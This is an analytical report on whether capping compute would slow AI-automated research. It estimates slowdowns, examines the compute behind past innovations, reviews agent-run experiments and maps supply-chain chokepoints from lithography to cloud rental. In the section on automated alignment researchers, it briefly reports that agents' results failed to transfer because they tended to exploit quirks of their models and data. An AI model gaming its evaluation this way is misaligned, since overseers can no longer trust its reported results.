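The best-known estimate of how much less compute would slow human researchers comes from *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), part of the AI 2027 scenario. Kokotajlo and Lifland drew on an informal poll that asked six AI safety researchers how fast they could work with a tenth of their compute. The median answer was 60% of their current speed. Kokotajlo and Lifland guessed that researchers at frontier companies depend more on compute, so they lowered the figure to 40%. They also estimated that a thirtyfold cut would reduce speed to 22%.

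Those two figures imply that the speed of research is proportional to compute raised to a power between 0.40 and 0.45. With an exponent of 0.43, a fivefold cut in compute slows progress by a factor of 5^0.43, or about 2.0. The poll's unadjusted median would give a factor of only 1.4. Individual answers ranged from 20% of current speed to no loss, which corresponds to a range from a threefold slowdown to none. A factor of two is plausible, but almost no data support it.

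The calculation changes once the researchers also run on chips. A fivefold cut now removes four fifths of the AI researchers along with four fifths of the experiments. Whitfill and Wu's production function has constant returns, which means that dividing both inputs by five divides research effort by five. How well one input can replace the other makes no difference, because the cut leaves no more of one to make up for the loss of the other. The table compares the two cases, with equal weights on compute and labor:

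| σ | Fall in research effort with human researchers | Fall in research effort with AI researchers |
|---|---|---|
| close to 0 | 5 times | 5 times |
| 0.5 | 3 times | 5 times |
| 1 | 2.2 times | 5 times |
| 2.58 | 1.8 times | 5 times |

Progress may fall by less than research effort, because many researchers working in parallel duplicate one another's work. The second Forethought paper uses an exponent of 0.6 for this effect. Applying the exponent to all research effort gives a slowdown of 5^0.6, or 2.6 times. Applying it only to the AI researchers, while counting the cut to their experiments in full, gives 3.6 times. A comment on Josephson's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, a guest post for Epoch AI, estimates 3.5 times by similar reasoning. It argues that a cut in compute reduces the number of AI researchers but leaves each one as capable and as fast as before.

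Under these estimates, the cut in compute would slow fully automated research by a factor of 2.6 to 5, compared with roughly 2 for human research. Automation therefore makes research more sensitive to such a cut, even if it also makes an acceleration on fixed compute more likely. When all research runs on chips, the cut slows every step by the same factor. This would delay an acceleration but not prevent it, so one that would have taken a year would take 2.6 to 5 years.

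Real research in late 2026 lies between these cases, since people still do part of the work. The developer could also reduce the effect on research by moving chips there from serving customers. If it used half its chips for research and then lost four fifths of the total, it could put all the remaining chips into research, and its research compute would fall by a factor of 2.5 instead of 5. It would then have no revenue from serving its models, so few companies could do this for long without support from investors or a government.

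### One cut or slower growth

A single cut in compute has a different effect from a lasting slowdown in its growth. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) model a lasting slowdown in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. They assume that experiment compute is the only input that limits algorithmic progress, and that efficiency and training compute together determine the time horizon. Because compute and time horizons have both grown steadily since 2019, they derive that the two growth rates are proportional, so halving the growth rate of compute would also halve that of the time horizon.

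Under this rule, if spending follows OpenAI's projections, in which growth slows from about 2028, AI that can complete month-long tasks half the time would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. For an 80% success rate, the delay would be seven years. Delays are longer for harder milestones because more of the progress toward them falls in the period of slow growth.

The forecast's dates are already outdated because it used a time horizon that doubles every seven months, while newer METR data in Tadepalli's paper show it doubling every 131 days since 2023. The assumption about experiments is also as favorable as possible to a hardware limit, since it rules out an explosion driven by AI labor. Whitfill and colleagues tested the forecast's link between training compute and time horizon on two families of AI models, with the models in each family differing mainly in size. The data fitted reasonably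 well, but Whitfill and colleagues do not consider the evidence decisive.

Under the same assumptions, a single fivefold cut delays progress without permanently slowing it. The world's stock of AI computing power has grown about 3.3-fold a year. A developer that lost four fifths of its compute and then grew at that rate would be back at its old level after about 16 months. Its research would end up about 16 months behind its original path and stay there. To slow research for longer, a regulator would have to restrict growth year after year.

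### When training runs shrink too

All of these slowdown estimates assume that experiments are useful in proportion to the compute they use. If only near-frontier experiments matter, the effect of a compute cap depends on how it affects training runs. The table shows a developer with ten units of R&D compute, one for its final training run and nine for experiments, which is roughly how OpenAI divided its compute in 2024. It leaves out research inference and assumes that a near-frontier experiment is as large as the final run.

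| Limit | Final run | Experiments | Near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 9 | 9 |
| Everything cut fivefold | 0.2 | 1.8 | 9 |
| Total cut fivefold, final run kept at full size | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Final run cut fivefold, total unchanged | 0.2 | 9.8 | 49 |

If the cap shrinks training runs and experiments equally, the developer can run as many near-frontier experiments as before, and its human researchers would improve algorithms at the same pace. The released models would still be weaker, because they would have a fifth of the training compute. If efficiency triples each year, as is usually estimated, the developer would need about 18 months to make up the loss.

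If AI systems do the research, the same cap would also remove four fifths of the research labor. If research was limited mainly by experiments, many of those AI researchers would have been waiting for results anyway, and losing them would add little to the slowdown. If it was limited by labor, research could slow to as little as a fifth of its earlier speed. The outcome depends on how the developer divides its compute between running AI researchers and running experiments, which it has not disclosed.

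A cap on total compute slows research much more if the developer insists on a full-size final run. Competition encourages this, since customers pay for the best model available. But if every developer faces the same cap, each can train smaller models without falling behind, and the pressure to sacrifice experiments disappears. If the cap applies to only one company or country, rivals elsewhere would continue to train at full scale. The restricted developer could still run experiments close in size to its own largest models, but these would be small compared with the models it has to match.

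In the version of the model shown in the last row of the table, a rule that restricts only the size of training runs could speed up the search for better algorithms, because it frees compute for experiments and makes each near-frontier experiment require less compute. A limit meant to slow research would also have to cover experiments and research inference. Its effect would still depend on whether researchers can learn what they need from experiments far smaller than the models they want to improve.

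## How much AI research can be done on small machines?

A server with eight H100 chips could well fall under the exemption for small-scale compute that Sastry and colleagues recommend. OpenAI had about 200,000 times as much computing power as that server at the end of 2025. If automated researchers could find most improvements on one such server, a limit on large holdings of chips would do little to slow their research.

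### The compute behind 36 innovations

Barnett's paper estimates how much compute past discoveries took. It catalogs 36 innovations in pre-training, the stage in which a language model learns to predict text. Each was used in Meta's Llama 3, in DeepSeek-V3 from the Chinese company DeepSeek, or in the earlier versions those models built on. Barnett chose these two because they were the best open models of their time and their developers had described the training in detail.

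For each innovation, Barnett estimated the operations used to train every model in the paper that introduced it, then added them up. For the Transformer paper, the total is 4 × 10^19 FLOP, including the runs that tested variants of the design. The Transformer's inventors used one machine with eight Nvidia P100 chips, which together had less than a tenth of the speed of a single H100.

At 40% of their top speed, eight H100s perform about 8 × 10^21 FLOP in a month:

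8 chips × 10^15 FLOP/s × 0.4 × 2.6 million seconds ≈ 8 × 10^21 FLOP

At that rate, the experiments in the paper on FlashAttention, a faster way to compute a central step of the Transformer, would take a little over two days. The table shows the same calculation for other entries in the catalog.

| Innovation | Year | FLOP used in the paper | Time on eight H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 2017 | 4.0 × 10^19 | 3.5 hours |
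| FlashAttention | 2022 | 6.2 × 10^20 | 2.3 days |
| Grouped-query attention (saves memory when a model runs) | 2023 | 1.9 × 10^21 | 7 days |
| Chinchilla scaling laws (how to balance model size and training text) | 2022 | 1.05 × 10^23 | 1 year |
| Multi-head latent attention (saves more memory) | 2024 | 1.56 × 10^23 | 1.5 years |
| Multi-token prediction (trains a model to predict several tokens at once) | 2024 | 3.85 × 10^23 | 3.8 years |

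Nine of the 36 innovations took almost no operations. Most are faster ways of doing the same calculation. Because the result is mathematically identical, nobody has to train a model to check that it still learns, and a few steps are enough to measure the speed. But several of the nine spread the work over many chips, so testing them takes a large machine for a short time. One 2021 method for dividing a model among chips used hardware equivalent to about 480 H100s.

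Barnett then counted how many of the innovations would have met a compute cap. About half would have stayed within a cap set at the number of operations used to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, and about half within a hardware cap of eight H100s. Barnett concludes that caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and adds that the count if anything overstates their effect, because researchers under a cap could use less compute or run their machines for longer.

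The two caps would have stopped different work, however. Methods for dividing a model among many chips are not restricted by a limit on operations, and a limit on hardware still allows a long series of runs on a small machine. About 22 of the 36 innovations on Barnett's list exceed at least one of the caps, so a rule that combined them would have blocked roughly 60% of the list.

### Newer innovations used more compute

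The overall figure of one half also hides a steep trend. GPT-2 took about 2 × 10^21 FLOP to train, and sorting the catalog by date against that budget gives:

| Published | Innovations | Within GPT-2's training compute |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 to 2021 | 15 | 13 |
| 2022 to 2023 | 13 | 8 |
| 2024 | 8 | 0 |

Barnett finds that the number of operations used grew 2.53-fold a year (95% confidence interval 1.86 to 3.38), excluding innovations that needed almost none. Hardware speed grew 2.14-fold a year. Computing power per dollar rose only about 1.3-fold a year, so researchers were also spending more.

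If both trends continue to 2028, the median innovation will use hardware equivalent to about 1,000 H100s. Among innovations that need substantial operations, the median will use 10^24 FLOP, which would take eight H100s ten years. Barnett accepts that caps at those levels might slow progress by then. Such caps would still be 10 to 100 times lower than what developers used to train frontier models in 2025.

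The trend shows how much computing power researchers used, which may be far more than they needed. Seven of the eight projects from 2024 came from Meta or DeepSeek, which both had large clusters and good reason to test on large models. Researchers with fewer chips would run smaller experiments, abandon the unpromising ones sooner, and perhaps look for different kinds of improvement.

Other gaps in the data make research look as if it took less compute than it did. Most seriously, published papers report the experiments that worked and leave out failed attempts and early exploration, and nobody outside the laboratories knows how much compute those took. Many of the papers also stop before anyone has tested the idea on a large model. That test can take more compute than the discovery. In the example of one idea's path through a laboratory, the confirming run took about five times as many chip-hours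 as all twenty small runs together.

The catalog also leaves out secret innovations at companies such as OpenAI and Google, and all innovations in post-training, the later stages that turn a text predictor into a useful assistant or agent. Barnett found no hardware figures for 13 of the innovations, including all eight from 2024, so the result for a cap of eight H100s describes research only up to 2023.

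The count also gives every innovation the same weight. The Transformer counts for as much as a small saving in memory, so half of the innovations could account for nearly all of the progress or very little of it.

### Improvements that grow with the training run

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) started from an earlier estimate that better algorithms had made language-model training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They tried to reproduce that gain piece by piece to measure how much each innovation contributed.

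The first experiments were ablations, which change one component of a model to see how much it matters. Each one replaced a modern component of a small Transformer with an older version and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same accuracy. Most of the modern components reduced compute by less than a factor of two. Multiplying the separate reductions, including the one from switching to the Transformer itself, predicted a 21.7-fold reduction from the older design, but a model with all the changes achieved only 7.9-fold. Several improvements apparently fix the same weakness, so adding the second one helps less.

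Adding published estimates for improvements they did not test, such as better training data, raises the total to about 76-fold. Most of the supposed 22,000-fold gain was therefore missing at small scale.

The next experiments compared how designs improve as they get more compute. The main comparison was between the Transformer and the LSTM, an older kind of network that reads text one token at a time. Gundlach and colleagues trained both at a range of sizes and fitted a curve to the results:

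loss − 1.9 = A × C^(−α)

Loss measures how badly a model predicts text, and C is training compute. The 1.9 is the loss from the part of text that no model can predict, and A is a constant for each design. The exponent α, which sets how fast a model improves with compute, was 0.093 for the Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM.

The effect of that difference grows with compute. To match a Transformer trained with compute C, an LSTM needs compute proportional to C^(0.093/0.067), or about C^1.39. Each tenfold increase in the Transformer's compute therefore multiplies its advantage by about 2.4. In the experiments, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one.

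The Transformer is thus a scale-dependent improvement, one that saves more compute as training runs get larger. Gundlach and colleagues identify one other, a change in how developers divide compute between a larger model and more training text. In 2020, OpenAI researchers led by Jared Kaplan recommended putting most additional compute into larger models. DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla paper found that model size and the amount of training text should grow at the same rate. The two approaches perform similarly over part of the range that Kaplan's team tested, and the newer one performs better in larger runs.

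By extending the curves to a typical training budget for 2023, about 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, Gundlach and colleagues reconstruct most of the historical gain:

| Change | Estimated saving in compute |
|---|---|
| From the LSTM to the Transformer | 352 times |
| From Kaplan's recipe to Chinchilla's | 3.7 times |
| Improvements that save the same factor at every scale | 2.6 times |
| All together | 3,360 times |

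Since the gains multiply, Gundlach and colleagues compare their logarithms. On that measure, the two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of the reconstructed gain.

The exact numbers are not very reliable. The models had between 1.6 million and 29 million parameters, and the final experiments took three days on eight V100 chips, which together are about as fast as one H100. Epoch AI objects that the results rely on extrapolating over about five orders of magnitude, and that scale dependence might change over that range. With the curves fixed at a point inside the measured range, the total would fall to 485 if the gap between the two exponents were 25% smaller, and rise to 35,860 if it were 25% larger. The two scale-dependent changes would still provide most of the gain in either case.

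The result may not cover most of AI progress. Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments on training data, and Epoch AI argues that better data may explain most of the efficiency gains that others attribute to algorithms. Better data might help small models at least as much as large ones.

By contrast, Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* suggests that Gundlach and colleagues understate scale dependence. They assign a constant twofold compute saving to mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token. Forethought cites studies that put the saving at 7-fold or 20-fold in larger runs and find that it keeps growing.

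Small-scale progress has also been faster when measured in training time than in operations. Cunningham and colleagues note that the training time needed to match GPT-2's loss fell about 700-fold between 2019 and 2026. FlashAttention, for example, saves time without reducing the number of operations, so Gundlach and colleagues do not count it. Such an improvement is as useful as any other to a laboratory under a hardware cap, because it lets the laboratory run more experiments on the same chips.

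### Why an idea can be cheap to find and expensive to prove

The results of Barnett and of Gundlach and colleagues are consistent if discovering an algorithm is treated separately from using it. The Transformer required among the least compute of any entry in Barnett's catalog, and its experiments would take eight H100s an afternoon today. By the reconstruction above, it was also by far the most valuable entry. Its inventors could discover it on a small machine because it already performed better at that scale, but most of its value came later, when developers used it in runs thousands of times larger.

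Kaplan's team misjudged how models scale partly because the models it studied were small. The Chinchilla paper corrected the team's recipe with experiments that would take about a year on eight H100s.

A laboratory limited to small experiments may adopt ideas that fail at larger scale and discard ideas that would have worked there. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, as saying that many ideas "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale." To illustrate the second error, suppose a new method needs 25% more compute than the old one in a run of 10^18 FLOP, but its relative efficiency improves by a quarter with every tenfold increase in compute. Researchers who test it only at 10^18 FLOP would drop it, even though at 10^25 FLOP it would need about a quarter as much compute as the old method.

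Testing at several small sizes could reveal the trend. Gundlach and colleagues measured the difference between the LSTM and the Transformer this way, on hardware equivalent to a single H100. But they already knew which designs to compare, because other people had used both for a decade.

*Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) argues that careful tuning would make small-scale tests much more informative. Small models are unusually sensitive to settings such as the learning rate, which controls how much a model changes at each step. Researchers commonly try a small grid of settings, but it may take hundreds to reveal how a small model scales. Small runs use little enough compute to make this practical, and automated researchers would not tire of the work. According to the paper, small experiments should then show broadly how a model scales, but small errors would still compound when researchers extrapolate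 to an exact loss.

*Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (2026) describes a firmer limit on small-scale research. It acknowledges that results from small models have often predicted those of large ones, mostly for loss, which changes smoothly with scale. But some abilities appear only in larger models, and a scaling law may fail when the mix of training data changes. Small experiments alone cannot show that their results will hold at larger scale, so checking them requires larger runs. A small machine can produce promising ideas, but many of them may not work in large models.

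Research on small machines weakens a compute cap more if someone else has large ones. If a rule restricts research but lets frontier training continue, a small laboratory can pass an idea to a developer with the chips to test and use it. Forethought thinks it would be very hard to hold back algorithms while training runs grow, because good algorithms become more obvious at larger scale. Even a badly built Transformer would easily beat an LSTM at today's scale, so somebody would notice. If the rule also keeps every training run small, the same idea is much less useful, and fewer people can learn what it could do.

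### What AI agents have found on small models

Human researchers have already made at least one discovery on a small machine that was later used in very large models. The Muon optimizer, a method for adjusting a model's parameters during training, came out of a public contest to train a 124-million-parameter model as fast as possible on eight H100s. The Chinese developer Moonshot AI later used it to train Kimi K2, a trillion-parameter model. AI agents now do the same kind of small-scale research, but their published results have not been applied to models nearly as large.

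The best-known case is "autoresearch", a system built by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. Fortune (2026) reported that an agent worked for two days on the training of a small language model. It ran 700 experiments, about one every four minutes, and found 20 changes that shortened training. Together, the changes also sped up the training of a larger model by 11%, though that model was still small.

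*AutoData* (2026) describes a similar search for better training data. An agent wrote a recipe for choosing documents, trained a small GPT-2 model on the result, and revised the recipe based on the score. After a few hundred steps, its recipes beat those designed by people, and they also worked on models of several other sizes. Data selection suits this kind of search because each attempt takes little compute and produces a clear score. However, findings about data selection may transfer poorly to frontier models. Forethought cites a paper that found filtering helps when compute is scarce and does harm when there is enough of it.

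Contests with tight limits are another way to test agents. OpenAI's *What Parameter Golf taught us* describes a challenge to build the best language model that fits in 16 megabytes and trains in ten minutes on eight H100s. If the chips run at 40% of their top speed, one run takes about 2 × 10^18 FLOP. More than 1,000 people, many using coding agents, submitted over 2,000 entries.

*Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (2026) tested what agents could do on their own in the same challenge and two other small training tasks. Several agents each worked on a different part of the training recipe and shared their results, and no person chose any of the experiments. The agents improved the recipes by combining and adapting known techniques, but none of their ideas was as new as the Transformer had been. This matters because, in the reconstruction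 by Gundlach and colleagues, one new design produced a far larger gain than all the adjustments together.

Poor judgment may limit these agents more than a shortage of chips. According to *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026), agents can carry out complex experiments but struggle to pick changes that make a meaningful difference. They could learn better judgment from past experiments, but that takes many training runs. Training one model with 486 million parameters on 8 billion tokens takes about 45 hours on a B200, a newer and faster Nvidia chip. A server with eight B200s could do about 130 such runs a month, compared with Karpathy's 700 much smaller ones in two days.

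#### When the gains did not carry over

Some agents' findings have reversed when conditions changed. In *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026), an agent first improved an image classifier with 5.8 million parameters and then moved to one with 22 million. Mixup, which blends training images together, and label smoothing, which discourages overconfident predictions, both hurt the small model but helped the larger one. The larger model also had to distinguish 100 kinds of object instead of 10, and the paper attributes the reversals to that difference, so they are weak evidence about size alone. The agent kept using its old settings until a person prompted it to recheck them, which shows that an unsupervised agent can carry a wrong conclusion from one stage to the next.

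The clearest test against a production model is Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026). Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 looked for ways to train a strong model (4 billion parameters) using only the guidance of a weaker one (0.5 billion). Each method was scored by how much of the performance gap between the weak teacher and a perfectly trained student it closed. Two human researchers reached 23% in a week. After five more days, the agents reached 97%, at a cost of about $18,000.

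Anthropic then applied the agents' best method to Claude Sonnet 4, using its production training system, and found no statistically significant improvement. It tried only one method and scored it in a simple way, so other methods might still work. Anthropic attributes the result to agents' tendency to exploit quirks of the models and data they are given.

Later results were better. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that agents had found ways to reduce ten kinds of bad behavior, such as deception and flattery, in small models, and that the methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. That is encouraging, but it covers only a small part of the difference in size between these models and frontier models.

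Anthropic also let the agent experiment on a large model from the start. Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its alignment training. In 60 hours it tested more than 50 solutions, and the best closed 65% of the gap to a perfect safety score, compared with 72% for the released model. The winning method used just over 2,000 training examples. If each had 1,000 tokens and the model used 100 billion parameters per token, training on them once would take about 10^18 FLOP, less than a single run in the Parameter Golf contest.

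This makes post-training hard to limit with a cap on operations. An important experiment on a frontier model may use very few operations, although the researcher needs the model's files and enough chips to hold it. The experiment above concerned behavior rather than ability, and methods that make models more capable, such as reinforcement learning, may need far more computation.

### A laboratory with eight chips

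An automated laboratory with only one server of eight H100s would need about 3 days for the agents' own work, 14 days for the small runs and 68 days for the confirming run to test an idea like the one in the earlier example. It could take about four such ideas a year through the whole process, or about twenty if it skipped the confirming run. OpenAI's 2024 budget would be enough for more than 130,000.

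The laboratory could test many more ideas by using tiny models, as Karpathy's agent did, but it would know less about which ideas matter. It could also pay to use AI agents that run on another company's hardware. Anthropic's nine agents trained small models, but the agents ran on Claude Opus 4.6, in data centers far larger than anything the experiments needed. A cap that counted only the chips in the laboratory would not cover the computing used to run the agents. The company that serves the model could still stop the research by cutting off the laboratory's access, unless the laboratory could do the work with a model whose files anyone can download.

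## At which point in the hardware supply chain could control be applied?

A cloud company can stop a laboratory's research almost at once by closing the laboratory's account, but a ban on selling chipmaking machines would take years to have much effect. The table shows where else a government could intervene and roughly how long each restriction would take to affect research.

| Stage | Main suppliers in 2026 | Governments with direct authority | Delay before research is affected |
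|---|---|---|---|
| Lithography machines | ASML | Netherlands | Years |
| Chip fabrication | TSMC | Taiwan | 3 to 7 months |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | South Korea, United States | 2 to 5 months |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC | Taiwan | 2 to 5 months |
| Chip design and sale | Nvidia, Google, AMD, Amazon | United States | Weeks to 3 months |
| Running data centers | Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta, Oracle | The host country, and the United States for most owners | None |
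| Rented cloud capacity | Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Oracle, CoreWeave | The host country, and the United States for most providers | None |

### Stock and flow

Restrictions on chipmaking machines limit how fast chip production can grow, while restrictions on chip sales limit how many new chips are added to data centers. Only restrictions on data centers, or on the companies that rent them out, affect the chips already running there.

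Suppose the world has 100 units of AI compute today and the total grows 3.3-fold a year, reaching 330 units a year from now. If deliveries of new chips stopped today, the world would still have its existing 100 units in a year, about 70% less than it would have had otherwise.

| Restriction | Compute after one year | Compute after two years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 330 | 1,089 |
| Chip production frozen at today's rate | 219 | 339 |
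| No new chips | 100 | 100 |
| No new chips, and half the installed chips switched off | 50 | 50 |

The frozen-production row approximates a ban on new chipmaking machines. When compute grows 3.3-fold a year, the world is adding chips at a rate of about 119 units a year (100 × ln 3.3). Existing factories could keep making chips at that rate, so total compute would still more than triple in two years.

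The 70% figure depends on the growth rate. *Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months* (2026), a summary of Epoch AI's data, gives a 90% confidence interval of 2.7-fold to 4.1-fold for annual growth, so a one-year halt would remove between 63% and 76%. Growth has since slowed. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* lists a November 2026 finding that capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, which lowers the figure to 62%.

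If sales halted, the compute in use would still grow for a while, because buyers would be installing chips they had already received. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), sellers had supplied about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. About 16 million of these were running if installation took three months, or about 12 million if it took six. Installing the rest would have raised the compute in use by 25% to 67%.

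The leading developers could also keep adding compute by outbidding other users for existing chips. OpenAI and Anthropic together used an estimated 15 to 20% of the compute in operation at the end of 2025. If their share rose to 40%, their compute would at least double even if no new chips were made. A halt in production would therefore immediately slow the growth of the world's total compute, but it might take much longer to slow the companies that do the most automated research.

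### Machines that make chips

ASML's extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines are the narrowest point in the supply chain. ASML's *Annual Report 2025* records sales of 48 of them in 2025 and 44 in 2024. In July 2026, ASML (2026) put its capacity for the standard type at around 65 machines for the year. It plans to increase capacity by 30% for 2027 and is considering another 30% for 2028, which would bring the total to about 110 machines a year.

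Even with that expansion, ASML said in October, its capacity would fall short of demand in both 2027 and 2028 (Nordqvist, 2026, *ASML weighs more capacity after a record €11.7 billion quarter*). Customers are already eager to secure orders for 2030 (Shilov, 2026, *ASML reports record quarter, vows to expand capacity*). A government that blocked new orders today would therefore mostly affect chips made in the 2030s, unless it also stopped deliveries of machines already ordered.

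The Dutch government could do either. According to ASML's *2025 Tax Report*, the company assembles the vast majority of its lithography machines in Veldhoven and usually ships new ones directly from the Netherlands. The Netherlands has restricted exports of some machines since 2023. Equipment for etching wafers or depositing thin layers on them comes largely from American and Japanese companies such as Applied Materials, Lam Research and Tokyo Electron, so the United States and Japan also have some control at this stage.

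Control could be applied to the maintenance of chipmaking machines. Services and upgrades for machines that customers already own brought ASML €8.2 billion in 2025, a quarter of its sales. If ASML stopped supplying parts and engineers, existing factories would probably lose output well before a ban on new machines had much effect. But this would also reduce the supply of chips for phones, cars and hospitals, which the same factories make.

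### Chip factories

TSMC has about 90% of the world's capacity for making advanced chips. Epoch AI estimates that the four largest designers of AI chips (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used only about 12% of advanced wafers, the silicon discs from which manufacturers cut chips, in 2025. Most of the rest went into products such as phones and personal computers.

This makes a general shortage of wafers, or of the machines that print them, a poor way to limit AI. AI companies could outbid phone makers for existing capacity. If they had bought another 12% of the wafers in 2025, their supply would have doubled without any new factories or machines. Taiwan's government would have to restrict AI chips specifically, for example by requiring TSMC to get permission before making them. TSMC could follow such a rule because it manufactures from its customers' designs and knows what it is producing.

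The effect would still take months to appear. Epoch AI assumes that a finished wafer becomes a chip for sale after about 10 weeks, and its earlier work assumed 16 weeks for fabrication. Installation can take up to another three months. A ban that applied only to new wafers would take even longer to have an effect, because factories would finish the wafers already in production.

Chip companies also hold inventory. Nvidia had $21.4 billion of it in January 2026, including unfinished chips and parts. It reportedly held about 700,000 finished H200 chips at the end of 2025. An H200 performs about as many operations per second as an H100, so these chips equaled roughly 4% of all the AI compute ever sold.

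### Memory and packaging

An AI chip also needs high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that supply data quickly enough to keep the processor busy. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make nearly all of it. TSMC then joins the memory to the processor on a thin layer of silicon, a process called advanced packaging.

High-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging are much more specific to AI than wafer production is. In 2025, four AI chip designers used more than 90% of the world's supply of both, by value. Restricting this supply would affect few other products. AI companies also could not get around the restriction by outbidding phone makers, because phone makers buy almost none of either.

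Recent shortages show that these components can limit AI production. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) identifies packaging as the main bottleneck in late 2024 and early 2025. Memory then became scarcer, and Epoch AI expects the shortage to last through 2027. Customers have reportedly offered to pay for SK Hynix's new production lines, including the EUV machines. The shortages raised prices and limited growth, but the four designers' spending on components still rose from $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025.

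A control on memory would need South Korea and the United States to cooperate, or one of them to have influence over the other's companies. The United States has some influence over South Korean companies. For example, Samsung was selling large amounts of high-bandwidth memory to China until new US export controls effectively closed that market at the end of 2024. A control on packaging would currently need only Taiwan's cooperation, but TSMC's packaging capacity grew almost fivefold between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025. That suggests packaging lines are quicker to build than advanced chip factories, so a country cut off from TSMC might be able to replace its packaging sooner than its chip production.

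Memory and packaging are probably the best manufacturing targets for a government that wants to slow the growth of AI compute. They enter production about eight weeks before a chip is sold, so restricting them would have an effect within months. They also differ enough from the parts used in ordinary electronics to limit the side effects.

### Chip design and sale

Nvidia supplied 65.5% of the AI compute shipped in the last quarter of 2025, according to Voronoi's *Ranked*, a chart of the five largest designers. Google supplied about 22%, AMD and Amazon 5% each, and China's Huawei 3%. Four of the five are American, so the US government could apply controls to 97% of this supply through them.

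Existing US export controls do not cover most AI computing hardware, because they apply to chips leaving the country or going to foreign buyers, and the largest developers and cloud companies are American. Limiting these companies' purchases would require a domestic rule, and probably a new law.

A rule on sales would also miss chips that companies design for their own use. Google and Amazon have mostly installed their chips in their own data centers, so regulators had no sale to a customer to block. This gap is growing, as shipments of Google's chips through Broadcom, its manufacturing partner, doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026 to 2 million H100-equivalents. A rule could close the gap by covering every delivery from a factory, including those to the company that designed the chip.

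A chip may be in use soon after it is sold. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, took about three months to install new hardware in early 2025 but only weeks by the end of the year. After the sale, a regulator would have little time to act before the chip was added to the stock already in use.

### Who owns the installed chips and who uses them

Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone held about a quarter. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Chinese companies' share at just over 5%, not counting smuggled chips or capacity they rent abroad.

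Companies that own AI chips often rent them to other companies. OpenAI rents most of its compute from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic rents mainly from Amazon and Google. Google and Meta use part of their chips for frontier AI, but they also run advertising and recommendation systems on them, and Google rents many to customers.

Epoch AI's median estimates for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta's frontier laboratory and SpaceXAI add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. That was 38% of the world's running compute if chips took three months to install, and 51% if they took six. The five developers therefore probably used less than half of that compute, though the exact share depends on installation time, which nobody has measured well.

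A rule that covered only these five developers would be simple to administer and apply to the companies doing the most advanced research. But it would leave about 10 million H100-equivalents uncovered, more than eight times what Anthropic used. Another company could rent some of that capacity and hire researchers from the restricted developers. To prevent this, regulators would also have to cover the owners of that hardware.

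Applying control to the owners of the hardware would involve only a few more companies. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle already have contracts with their cloud customers and can cut off those customers' access. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* describes a system in which developers notify a government before training a highly capable model, and cloud companies check for that notice before providing large amounts of compute. A similar system could help enforce a limit on automated AI research, although cloud companies would need rules for telling that research from other work.

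However, a rule that let cloud companies judge their customers' research could create conflicts of interest. Google, for example, rents chips to Anthropic and competes with it. Google, Meta and SpaceXAI also own most of the chips that their frontier laboratories use, so no outside provider can cut off access to those chips. A government would have to regulate each company as both owner and developer.

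A company can also gain compute by renting chips already installed in another company's data center. In 2026 SpaceXAI agreed to rent Anthropic its whole Colossus 1 data center, which has about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2. Colossus 1 alone equaled a quarter of the compute Anthropic had at the end of 2025. Controls on factories and chip sales would not have affected that deal. A compute cap on Anthropic would have to count rented chips as well as owned ones.

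Foreign data centers make enforcement harder still. The UN board warns that developers could rent capacity in another jurisdiction to avoid controls. The United States could extend a rule to American companies' sites abroad, but it would need the cooperation of other governments to apply the rule to their companies. For example, G42, an Emirati company, owns the site of OpenAI's planned Stargate UAE data center. Epoch AI expects that site to reach 2 million H100-equivalents by 2028, more than OpenAI used worldwide at the end of 2025.

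AI developers may soon use a much larger share of the world's compute. In one illustration by Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20% of the total and expand a third faster than it does. Their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five. A rule on developers would then cover most of the world's AI compute. Developers would also have little compute left to take from other users, so their growth would depend much more directly on new chips, and controls on manufacturing would slow them sooner.

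### How visible data centers are

The largest data centers are hard to hide. Epoch AI's *Data centers* lists four sites that each hold more than 700,000 H100-equivalents:

| Site | Owner | Power for computers | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | SpaceXAI | 946 MW | 1.11 million |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | Oracle | 824 MW | 1.02 million |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon | 1,037 MW | 0.82 million |
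| Fairwater Atlanta, Georgia | Microsoft | 636 MW | 0.77 million |

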